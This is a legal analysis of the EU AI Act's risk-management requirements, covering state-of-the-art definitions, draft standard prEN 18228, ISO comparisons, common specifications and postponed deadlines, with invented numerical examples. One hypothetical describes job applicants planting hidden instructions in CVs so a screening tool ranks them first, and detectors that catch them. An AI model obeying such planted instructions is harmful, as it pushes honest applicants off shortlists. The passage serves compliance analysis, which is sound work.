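The AI Act's phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" combines two steps of the ladder. "State of the art" belongs to the middle step, while "generally acknowledged" sounds like the lowest. The official German version mixes them too (*allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*). The lower step is the more convincing reading, because the words "generally acknowledged" would otherwise add nothing. The Commission's summary of Article 8 refers to "the latest developments in AI technology", which suggests a higher step, but the summary is not binding and fits the text poorly.

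### Two definitions for two regimes

The draft risk management standard for high-risk systems supports the lower position. iTeh Standards reproduces its definition of the state of the art, which comes from an international guide and describes a developed stage of technical capability based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". A note equates this with what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". The state of the art does not necessarily include the latest research if that research is still experimental or technically immature.

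The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what the providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. The draft standard's "state of the art" is therefore close to the Code's "best practice", and the Code's "state of the art" goes further.

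Providers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models, to model how harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. For safety mitigations, the Code only requires "appropriate" measures, which can be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Under a recital, however, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

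The difference between the definitions is defensible, since a failure of the most capable models could do more harm than a failure of most single products. It also has some basis in the Act, because Article 55 omits "generally acknowledged". However, Article 55 also refers to "standardised" protocols, and methods at the forefront of research are seldom standardised. A model provider could use that word to argue that the Code sets a stricter standard than the Act. This argument would not help a provider that has signed the Code and wants to rely on it.

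### One detector, two duties

Some job applicants hide instructions in their CVs, such as white text on a white background telling the software to rank them first. In a hypothetical example, a CV-sorting tool receives 2,000 such CVs a year. The usual text filter catches 90 per cent, so 200 get through, and each pushes an honest applicant off a shortlist. A newer detector, which reads the internal signals of the tool's language model, catches 99 per cent, so only 20 get through. The detector is on the market and independent tests confirm that it works, but only 2 of 20 providers use it.

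The company that developed the language model has a similar problem. Its model receives 2,000 disguised requests a year for help with cyberattacks on hospitals. Here too, the filter misses 200 and the detector misses 20.

| | CV tool, under the draft standard's definition | Language model, under the Code's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the detector | Not yet generally accepted good practice | At the forefront, beyond best practice |
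| Duty to use it as a safeguard | None from the state of the art alone | Usually yes, since the filter cannot conclusively rule out the risk |
| Duty to use it in testing, if it reveals dangerous answers that other tests miss | None from the state of the art alone | Yes, or another method at least as advanced |

Article 8(1) does not require the provider of the CV tool to replace its filter. The model's provider would need a good explanation for keeping the filter, and the Code requires it to record why it relies on a particular best practice or more advanced method. The provider may use a different safeguard if it works at least as well.

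On the middle step of the Kalkar ladder, the CV tool would probably need the detector too, because the technique is available and effective. Since the standard is limited to what is "generally acknowledged", the provider does not have to upgrade the tool, and 180 more applicants a year are left off the shortlist.

Article 9(5) still requires the provider of the CV tool to reduce risks through adequate design as far as technically feasible. The detector is plainly feasible, whether or not other firms use one. The provider could reply that Article 8(1) applies to all the requirements, so a design is "adequate" if it reflects generally accepted good practice. This argument is reasonable, but it would make "technically feasible" almost redundant. A cautious provider would install the detector unless it had a reason not to other than its competitors' practice.

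### Fields without settled practice

For much of AI, nobody can say what the generally accepted good practice is. BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, suggests determining the state of the art from existing standards or from solutions proven in practice, but providers of AI agents, for instance, often have neither. They cannot simply wait for the harmonised standards either. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the Act's robustness requirement, those standards must themselves reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and contain concrete, verifiable specifications. Standards bodies therefore have to write down a consensus that may not exist yet.

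The objection is weaker for the more ordinary parts of the work, such as keeping test data separate from training data, which is good practice for nearly any system. The draft standard's definition also covers findings from science and experience in general, so a provider can draw on other fields. German emissions law similarly gives particular weight to comparable processes that have worked in practice. A firm whose agent makes payments could start from the limits and double checks that banks already use for their staff.

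Where no established practice exists, Article 8(1) gives little guidance, but Article 9 still applies, so a provider may not accept a risk merely because nobody has developed a good way to control it. The lack of practice also makes risk estimates less certain, which is a reason to leave a wider safety margin. The Code refers to the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

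### Who decides what good practice is

If the state of the art depends on what an industry does, the industry can keep the standard low. Twenty providers of CV tools could all keep using the old filter because they find the detector inconvenient, and the filter would remain good practice. Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in official approval of what they regard as best practice, and that their criteria for judging this are not always transparent.

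One remedy is to assess measures publicly. The German industry association TeleTrusT rates IT security measures by a published method in its catalogue *State of the art* and invites public comment on its recommendations at each update. A similar catalogue for AI safeguards would let researchers point out that a better detector exists. The Code's definition offers another remedy, since the forefront of research can include a university's method that no provider has adopted. However, the largest AI companies do much of this research themselves, and outsiders may be unable to test a method on a model they cannot access.

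Publicity helps less in deciding how much harm may remain. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies typically avoid hard normative questions, so a catalogue or standard may recommend the detector without indicating whether 20 displaced applicants a year are too many. Authorities and courts can reject the industry's view of good practice, but usually only once the product is on sale.

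### Systems already sold

Suppose that two years later, 16 of the 20 providers use the detector. Using it is now generally accepted good practice, so any provider that launches a new CV tool has to take it into account. The Act is less clear about tools that employers bought with the old filter.

EU product law normally judges a product by the rules and techniques that exist when it first goes on the market. A provider can also point out that the AI Act lacks a sentence like the one in Article 25 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. As Schmitz explains, that article expressly requires companies to consider the state of the art both when they design their data processing and while they carry it out.

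On the other hand, Article 9 requires providers to review and update their risk management throughout the life of the system. Article 72 requires them to use monitoring data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the requirements, and Article 20 requires corrective action if they have reason to think it does not. Article 8(1) also sets no cut-off date for the state of the art.

These provisions oblige a provider to check whether its earlier judgement still holds, but not to install every improvement. If applicants learn to evade the filter and it now misses 1,000 manipulated CVs a year, the provider has to act, even if no better filter is on the market. The detector can also undermine the original judgement even if the number of errors stays the same. A provider that accepted 200 displaced applicants because nobody could do better loses that reason once most of its competitors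 can. It would have difficulty justifying the old filter in online software, which it can update for all customers at once.

Under Article 111, a system sold before the high-risk rules start to apply is generally subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

The Code is more explicit about models. Signatories must keep their risk management framework at least state of the art, and assess it at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. They must maintain appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life. A company that has published its model for download cannot recall the copies, so it has to leave a wider safety margin before release.

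### When good practice leaves a high risk

A provider that uses the best technique in its field may still face an unacceptable risk. Even if every provider installed the detector, the language model would still answer 20 disguised requests for help with attacks on hospitals each year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attackers could do with the answers, not on how many providers use the detector.

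In the Kalkar decision, the court accepted that the law allowed some residual risk, because nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the graver the possible harm, the lower it had to be. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a public authority determined which residual risk was acceptable. Article 9 of the AI Act leaves that judgement to the provider, so a provider has more reason to explain it than the German authority had.

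The draft standard also distinguishes the state of the art, which it defines by good practice, from acceptable risk, which it defines by the current values of society. Under its introduction, the provider evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable and also takes the state of the art into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. The Code's test of acceptable risk is also separate from the state of the art, and applies however advanced a signatory's evaluations and safeguards are.

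Even when current techniques cannot make a system safer, its provider can usually limit what the system does or who may use it. The provider therefore usually cannot rely on the limit in Article 9(3) to justify an unacceptable risk. The company behind the language model could restrict certain cybersecurity functions to customers whose identity it has checked. If no such limit makes the risk acceptable, it should not release the model.

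Meeting the state of the art is still useful evidence that a provider has not overlooked an ordinary safeguard, and for a minor harm, little more may be necessary. A CV tool that displaces 20 applicants a year despite using the best available detector is probably acceptable in that respect. If the provider used the old filter and displaced 200, it would have a weak case in arguing that 200 was also a small number, because it would have to explain why 180 people should lose a fair chance that a common technique would have given them.

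## The draft European risk management standard and ISO/IEC 23894

Most providers will probably follow prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management, once it is ready, rather than work out the meaning of Article 9 for themselves. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrotechnical standards, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. The Commission later asked the two bodies for standards to support the AI Act.

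The May 2026 draft leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its scope covers a process for managing risk, and according to the opening pages reproduced by iTeh Standards, it requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risks but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The project's earlier plans were more ambitious. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee, still announced methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, but added that a revised scope was awaiting approval.

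### What the draft asks of a provider

Suppose a company sells credit-scoring software to banks, which is high-risk under Annex III. All figures for it are invented.

Setting acceptability criteria starts with top management, which the draft defines as the people who direct the provider at the highest level. Their responsibilities under clause 4.2 include a policy for how the criteria are set. The policy is more general than the criteria. It might state that no group of loan applicants may fare much worse than the others, and that the provider will consult debt advisers before it sets any figures.

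Clause 4.4 covers risk acceptance criteria. One criterion might be that the software wrongly refuses at most 2 per cent of the creditworthy people in any group. The clause has one process for criteria on single residual risks and another for criteria on the overall residual risk, in line with the two judgements in Article 9(5). The company must also write a risk management plan, keep a file of its records and use competent staff.

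The risk analysis in clause 6 covers the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the system characteristics that affect risk. The provider uses these to identify hazards and how they could harm someone. The draft distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard. For example, software that cannot read foreign credit records is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when someone with such a record applies for a loan, and the harm occurs when the bank wrongly refuses them.

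The provider then estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If a risk is too high, clause 9 requires control measures in a set order of priority, so a provider that follows the standard has less freedom over their order than Article 9(5) might allow. The provider has to verify that the measures work, evaluate the remaining risk and check that it has dealt with every risk it identified. It evaluates the overall residual risk separately, reviews the whole process and, after the product is on sale, keeps collecting information and acting on it.

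### The medical device standard behind it

The draft's introduction refers to "product-safety-focused risk management", and most of the draft's structure comes from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. The sentence about acceptable risk levels is nearly identical in both, except that ISO 14971 has "manufacturers" where the draft has "providers".

| Step | ISO 14971 (2019) | prEN 18228 (May 2026) |
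|---|---|---|
| Management policy for setting criteria | Clause 4.2 | Clause 4.2 |
| Acceptability criteria | Part of the risk management plan | Clause 4.4, with separate processes for single and overall risk |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Clauses 5 and 6 | Clauses 6 and 7 |
| Testing | No separate clause | Clause 8 |
| Risk control | Clause 7 | Clause 9 |
| Weighing a residual risk against benefits | Clause 7.4 | No separate clause |
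| Overall residual risk | Clause 8 | Clause 10 |
| Review | Clause 9 | Clause 11 |
| Activities after sale | Clause 10 | Clause 12 |

The missing clause on benefits is the most important difference. If a medical device fails its maker's own risk criteria and the maker cannot practicably reduce the risk further, the maker may still show that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. Neither the AI draft nor Article 9 has a separate step of this kind, though a provider could still take benefits into account when it writes its criteria.

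The committee also changed the definition of harm it took from ISO/IEC Guide 51. It added interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property or the environment only if that damage can lead to such interference or to injury. This limit may narrow the definition less than it seems, because the EU Charter also protects property.

### Criteria without levels

The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the truth of something, and it has an annex on such evidence for acceptability criteria. An objective criterion is therefore best understood as one that is based on evidence and that an outsider can check. "Refuse at most 2 per cent of creditworthy people" is objective in this sense, unlike "treat applicants fairly". An objective criterion can still be far too lax, since an outsider can check a limit of 20 per cent just as easily.

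In defence of the draft, a single numerical limit would be no more workable in a general standard than in the Act itself. According to the draft's introduction, other standards or laws can require particular methods for particular systems, so a standard just for credit scoring could add a limit.

The omission might cause trouble when the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, officials will use a checklist under which a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The draft lets each company choose its own limits and has a clause on staff competence. However, Article 9 itself requires a procedure, so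 a standard that supports it has to deal with what companies do.

In 2022 the Commission cited the European edition of ISO 14971 under the Medical Devices Regulation, although that standard does not set acceptable risk levels either. The omission alone will therefore probably not block the AI standard.

For all but the simplest medical devices, a notified body usually reviews the manufacturer's risk management before sale, while most providers of AI systems listed in Annex III assess themselves. The same sentence in a standard therefore gives an AI provider more discretion than it gives a pacemaker manufacturer.

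It is uncertain how far the presumption of conformity would protect a provider with lax criteria. An authority could argue that the presumption does not extend to whether 20 per cent is acceptable, because the standard sets no levels of acceptable risk. The provider could answer that Article 9(5) requires only a judgement, which it made as the standard prescribes. Much will depend on Annex ZA, which lists the requirements the standard aims to cover. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that standards must specify exactly what they cover for this reason.

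### Why ISO/IEC 23894 was not enough

ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management, predates the draft. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in February 2024. The European version, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), is still guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, and "any organization" can adapt it to its own context. Its adoption gives no presumption of conformity without a citation in the Official Journal.

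ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a guide for managing risks of every kind. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and Schuett quotes its definition of risk management as coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation. The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. Uncertain sales of a new product are a risk in this sense, even if the product cannot hurt anyone.

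Article 9 is about the probability and severity of harm to people. An organisation using ISO/IEC 23894 can make protecting people one of its objectives, and an annex to the standard includes fairness and safety among the objectives to consider. But harm to an applicant then matters because the organisation has chosen that objective. Otherwise, the harm enters the assessment only through its effects on the organisation, such as lost customers.

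The two approaches also differ in how a company may respond to risk. ISO 31000 lists several options without putting safe design first, including sharing a risk through contracts or insurance and taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. Insurance protects the company's finances but does not prevent the harm. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to define risk criteria, but these express how much risk the organisation is willing to take. It has no rule that keeps a product off the market if the remaining risk to people is too high. It is also guidance, so it contains recommendations, while a harmonised standard needs requirements.

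In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, compared existing standards with the draft Act. Its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* found that the international standards partly covered the Act's requirements and that dedicated European standards were already planned for many of the gaps. A later JRC brief by Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues described the standards the Act needed. According to the Irish Computer Society's *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), one expectation is that they make the interdependencies and trade-offs between the requirements explicit. General guidance that any organisation can adapt is not written to explain how the Act's requirements affect one another.

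The Commission has formally assessed whether a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, could support Article 17 on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective. The same objection applies to ISO/IEC 23894, since both standards take the organisation's point of view.

ISO/IEC 23894 remains useful because providers still have to manage their own business risks, which prEN 18228 expressly leaves out. ISO/IEC 23894 also addresses organisations that use AI, so a bank could apply it to AI software it has bought, whereas prEN 18228 is meant for providers.

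### One hazard in two files

Each year, 5,000 creditworthy people who recently moved from abroad apply for loans at banks that use the credit-scoring software. The software cannot read the foreign credit records of 1,000 of them, and it wrongly refuses 30 per cent of those applicants. An annex to ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and the probability that it leads to harm. Here these are 0.2 and 0.3, so the probability of harm is 0.06, and 300 of the 5,000 people are wrongly refused. The rate for other creditworthy applicants is 1 per cent.

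The provider estimates a 5 per cent chance each year that a bank or an authority will discover the problem, which would cost the provider €2 million in compensation and lost contracts.

| Entry in the file | Under ISO/IEC 23894, with commercial objectives | Under prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | A customer or authority discovers the problem | The software refuses a creditworthy person because it cannot read their record |
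| Who suffers | The provider | The applicant |
| Consequence | A loss of €2 million | No loan, and possible interference with the right to non-discrimination |
| Size of the risk | An expected loss of €100,000 a year | 6 per cent of creditworthy newcomers, or 300 people a year |
| Yardstick | The loss the provider is willing to bear | At most 2 per cent in any group |
| Possible response | Insurance for €120,000 a year | Foreign credit data for €400,000 a year |

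The first column describes a sensible business decision. The provider pays €120,000 a year to remove the risk of a sudden €2 million loss, and the banks continue to refuse 300 people.

Under the draft standard, the provider has to reduce the 6 per cent rate of wrongful refusal. If foreign credit data cut the share of newcomers with unreadable records from 20 to 6 per cent, that rate falls to 0.06 × 0.3, or 1.8 per cent, and 90 people are affected. This meets the criterion for this risk, but the provider still has to evaluate the overall risk.

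A conscientious provider using ISO/IEC 23894 could list fairness among its objectives, record the 300 refusals and buy the data. A provider that had set its limit at 7 per cent under prEN 18228 would meet its own criterion without buying anything, although Article 9(5) would still require the feasible design improvement. The draft ensures that the provider records harm to applicants, but how well it protects them depends on the limit the provider chose.

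### What the EU's highest court has decided about standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary documents written by private bodies, but the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law once the Commission has cited them. It first held this in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction*. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed stone used under a Dublin youth centre whose floors and ceilings later cracked, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because citation gives the standard legal effects. The ruling also requires the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and to check the final drafts before citing them.

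If the Commission cites prEN 18228, a national court that is unsure what the standard means by objective criteria or the values of society could ask the Court of Justice to interpret them. The committee would then no longer have final authority over the meaning of its own text.

The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerns two non-profit organisations that asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, some of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law is. Loan applicants, or a charity that helps them, should therefore be able to get the risk management standard from the Commission once it is cited.

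They have no such right to the draft. The Commission argues that a standard has no legal effects before citation, and that it must refuse requests for preparatory papers because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure also covers minutes and lists of participants. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft at prices starting from €173.40.

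### Private bodies and public values

Ho-Dac reports a wider mistrust of harmonised standards among academics and civil society. Parliaments do not debate these standards and the Official Journal does not print their text, yet they can have a value close to that of law. This objection carries more weight for AI than for a product like crushed stone, because the AI standards also concern fundamental rights. Ho-Dac, who volunteers as an expert on the French standards committee for AI, nevertheless wants the standards to cover fundamental rights. A standard that ignored those rights would leave out many of the risks the Act is meant to reduce, and standards can teach engineers what the rights involve.

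The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate JTC 21 and that outsiders cannot learn whom its experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The Commission replied that, according to a 2025 survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. The true share may be lower, because only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC warns that the sample may not be representative. If the other 49 all came from industry, the share could be as low as 38 per cent. The figure also combines civil society organisations with public authorities and independents, and the number of members is little evidence of who has the time to write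 drafts.

The Commission also argues that the committee needs industry's technical knowledge, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether. These are good reasons to let companies take part but poor reasons to keep affiliations secret, since a company's engineers can contribute under its name.

Organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have guaranteed access to the standards process. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they sit as observers on the technical committees and as experts in the working groups, and they may comment on drafts. The small-business organisation chairs the group that is writing prEN 18228. EU grants pay for much of this work, but the sums are modest. For example, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives about €366,000 a year on average for standardisation in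 all fields.

Time pressure has made participation harder. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the governing boards asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts, and allowed publication without a final formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends these exceptional measures as balancing speed with inclusiveness. A consumer group that has not yet been able to fund an expert is unlikely to get a place in the drafting groups.

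The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and how they fitted together. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to it.

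These safeguards do little about the level of acceptable risk, because a review can only examine what a standard contains. By leaving out levels, the committee avoided a decision it had no democratic mandate to make. The provider now makes that decision, though it has no such mandate either and has a financial interest in the answer. The committee still made some value judgments through its definitions, such as who counts as vulnerable, and the criticism applies directly to the committee for those.

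### The public enquiry of 2026

JTC 21 finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to comment in May 2026. In a public enquiry, people from any member country can comment through their national standards body without being members of it, and the national bodies then vote. The Swedish standards body closed comments on 1 July (SIS, 2026) and the Finnish body on 9 July (SFS, 2026). DIN opened the German enquiry only in September and closed it on 11 November.

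Neither the vote result nor the comments appear to have become public by early December 2026. A draft can fail at this stage, as the sister draft on quality management, prEN 18286, did. Its enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and it failed both tests for approval, the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. A working group then went through proposed answers to the comments at a five-day meeting in London.

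## Late standards, common specifications and the postponed deadlines

The failed vote on the quality management draft added to a delay that had begun much earlier. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, in request M/593. According to a presentation by the Council of the European Union, the standards were due in April 2025, more than a year before the original start of the high-risk rules in August 2026.

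The standards were late partly because the committee was writing them for an unfinished law. The first request relied on the 2021 proposal, and the legislators kept changing the text until 2024. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission then issued a second request, M/613, through its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The Commission acknowledged that the subject was technically complex and novel, but gave the two bodies only ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, to deliver standards on ten subjects, and they missed that deadline too.

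According to ETUC, the technical board stopped registering new AI projects in late September 2025 unless they were directly linked to the Commission's request. In October, CEN-CENELEC introduced the drafting group of already active experts and the option of skipping the final vote. It wanted the group to finish the six most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed the move.

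Skipping the vote means that the committee deals with comments from the public enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Even if a consumer group convinced everyone that the risk management draft needs stricter rules on acceptance criteria, the first edition could therefore appear without them.

| Subject of the standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
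| Risk management (prEN 18228) | In public enquiry from May, publication expected on 30 March 2027 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Draft of May 2026 |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | Project began in August 2026 |
| Datasets, robustness, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | Still in development |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates for EN 18286, including its adoption on 12 July. The Commission thus took about three months to cite the standard. At the same pace, it would cite the risk management standard in early July 2027, five months before the rules for Annex III systems start.

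That forecast may be optimistic. iTeh Standards lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry stage, which began almost 15 months later. Some of the draft's requirements also come from prEN 18229-1, which is unfinished. The Commission's second request expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the expected publication, so the Commission may have to extend it.

### Common specifications under Article 41

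Where standards are missing, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements in an EU regulation, for Articles 8 to 15 and for the duties of general-purpose model providers. The 2026 amendment left the article unchanged. According to Mondaq (2026), the Act's framework for standards has applied since 2 August 2026, although the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

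The Commission may adopt common specifications only if it has requested a harmonised standard and one of the following is true: no standards body accepted the request, the standard missed its deadline, the standard does not comply with the request, or it does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. In addition, the Official Journal must not contain a reference to a harmonised standard for the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

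For Article 9, the missed deadline of August 2025 satisfies the first condition in Article 41. The citation of EN 18286 does not prevent the second from being met, because that standard supports Article 17, which Article 41 does not cover. But the Commission expects a risk management standard in 2027, and it is debatable whether that is within a "reasonable period". Recital 121 describes common specifications as an exceptional fallback and asks the Commission to consider whether technical complexity caused the delay. The Commission had already attributed the delay to technical complexity in its second request.

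Before drafting common specifications, the Commission must inform the committee of member states that deals with standardisation. It must also consult the advisory forum, which includes industry, small firms, civil society and academics. A committee of member-state representatives then votes on the text.

A system that conforms to a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that conforms to a harmonised standard. Unlike a provider that departs from a harmonised standard, one that departs from a common specification must justify under Article 41(5) that its own technical solutions meet the Act's requirements to a level at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the common specification.

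The Commission does not seem to have proposed any common specifications for AI by early December 2026. Its officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering any, despite delays to the AI standards, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*.

### How medical device law uses them

Medical device law also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, but with a lower threshold than the AI Act. The Commission may do so if harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or if public health requires it, without waiting for a standards body to miss a deadline. It has used this power in quite different ways.

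Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346 covers products such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers, which resemble medical devices but have no medical benefit to weigh against their risks. It mainly prescribes how manufacturers must manage those risks and what they must tell users. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107, on tests for serious infections, sets numerical performance requirements. For example, a first-line HIV test must detect every truly positive sample in its evaluation and give a correct negative result for at least 99.5 per cent of ordinary blood donors.

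Standards bodies and industry associations generally want common specifications to remain a last resort. They argue that engineers in the committees know the technology better than officials, and that companies selling worldwide need European rules that match international standards. Experts might also be less willing to spend years on drafts that the Commission can replace. The standards bodies also have a commercial interest, since they sell their standards, while regulations are free to read.

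These arguments are fairly strong for test methods but weaker for deciding how much harm is acceptable. That is not a technical question, and the Commission could still ask engineers what is achievable.

### Whether the Commission could set an acceptable level

The draft risk management standard lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the wording of the Act would probably allow the Commission to set levels itself through common specifications. The Act defines these as technical specifications, which under the EU's Standardisation Regulation can include levels of performance, health and safety. The common specifications for HIV tests are a precedent for setting such a level in numbers.

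Timing is a bigger obstacle. The lack of a risk level in a standard is not in itself one of the four grounds in Article 41, so the Commission would have to rely on the missed deadline and adopt common specifications before it cites the standard. After citation, the Commission would face the same dispute as an authority that challenges lax criteria, over whether a standard without risk levels covers that part of Article 9.

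Setting the acceptable level of risk may also be too political a choice for a common specification, which the Commission adopts by implementing act. Implementing acts exist to apply a law uniformly, and the legislators must settle the law's essential elements themselves. A limit on how many creditworthy people a bank's software may wrongly refuse could well be an essential element. On the other hand, member states would vote on the specification, and providers could still depart from it.

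A provider would find it harder to justify departing from a set risk level than from a set method. Suppose a common specification for credit scoring allowed wrongful refusals of at most 2 per cent in any group. A provider with a rate of 3 per cent could not justify it by describing a careful procedure. It could justify the rate if its design required bank staff to review every refusal and tests showed that they corrected half of the errors, leaving 1.5 per cent. The Commission would also need to set a separate level for each kind of use.

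### From a moving start date to fixed ones

The Commission instead proposed postponing the rules on 19 November 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) tied their start to the availability of standards and other support. The rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that this support was adequate, and to AI in regulated products twelve months after that decision. The latest start dates, with or without a decision, would have been 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

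Under that plan, a decision on 1 March 2027 would have obliged makers of CV-sorting tools to comply from 1 September. The advantage was that the rules could start as soon as companies had the means to follow them. But companies could not have known the date in advance, and those whose engineers help to write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly.

The Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept only the two latest dates. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started for Annex III systems. It postponed the rules by 16 months for those systems and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

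*The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note from Legal 500, advises companies not to plan on another extension because the dates no longer depend on standards. That is prudent, though legislators could amend the Act again if the standards were still missing in late 2027.

The amendment also creates more work for the standards bodies, because the Commission must request further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. Under recital 21, these documents should build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so most of the documents cannot be ready before the standards that are now late.

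### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the 2026 amendment, this exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. A hiring tool first sold in the EU on 1 December 2027 therefore stays outside the high-risk rules, and its maker may keep selling it to new customers. A rival launching an identical tool two days later must first carry out the whole Article 9 procedure.

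The exemption covers operators, which include deployers. A supermarket that uses the older tool therefore has no duty under Article 26 to monitor it or to tell applicants about it, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The rules are less clear about what ends the exemption. The article refers to "significant changes", while recital 39 also refers to a design that "remains unchanged". The Act's original recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had that assessment. Replacing the language model inside the tool would probably end the exemption, and correcting a button label would not. It is unclear whether yearly retraining on new data would.

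Companies that launch early to benefit from the exemption therefore cannot improve the product much without bringing it under the Act, and a hiring tool that stays as it was in 2027 may soon lose customers. But the same rule can discourage a provider from making an old system safer.

The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, so the maker of the benefits software would have to judge its residual risk by then even if the software had not changed.

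### The argument over delay

The legislators justified the postponement by the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. They expected that keeping the original date would raise costs and lead member states to apply the rules differently. Small firms have the most to lose from missing standards, because they can least afford lawyers to interpret Article 9. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

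The argument is strongest for biometric systems, because without standards or common specifications their providers need a notified body. If there were also too few notified bodies, a provider could have no lawful way to sell even an excellent system.

Delay harms the people the systems assess. In the credit-scoring example, buying foreign credit data would cut wrongful refusals of newcomers from 300 a year to 90. If the provider would buy the data only because the Act required it, a 16-month delay means 280 additional wrongful refusals. If the software is also exempt as an existing system, the 210 extra refusals a year continue until its design changes.

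Opponents can also point out that standards are voluntary and that much of Article 9 can be applied without them. A provider does not need a European standard to list hazards, test for skewed results or write down what it considers acceptable. Waiting for prEN 18228 gives providers a common procedure for these steps, but not an acceptable level of risk, which many of them most want to know.

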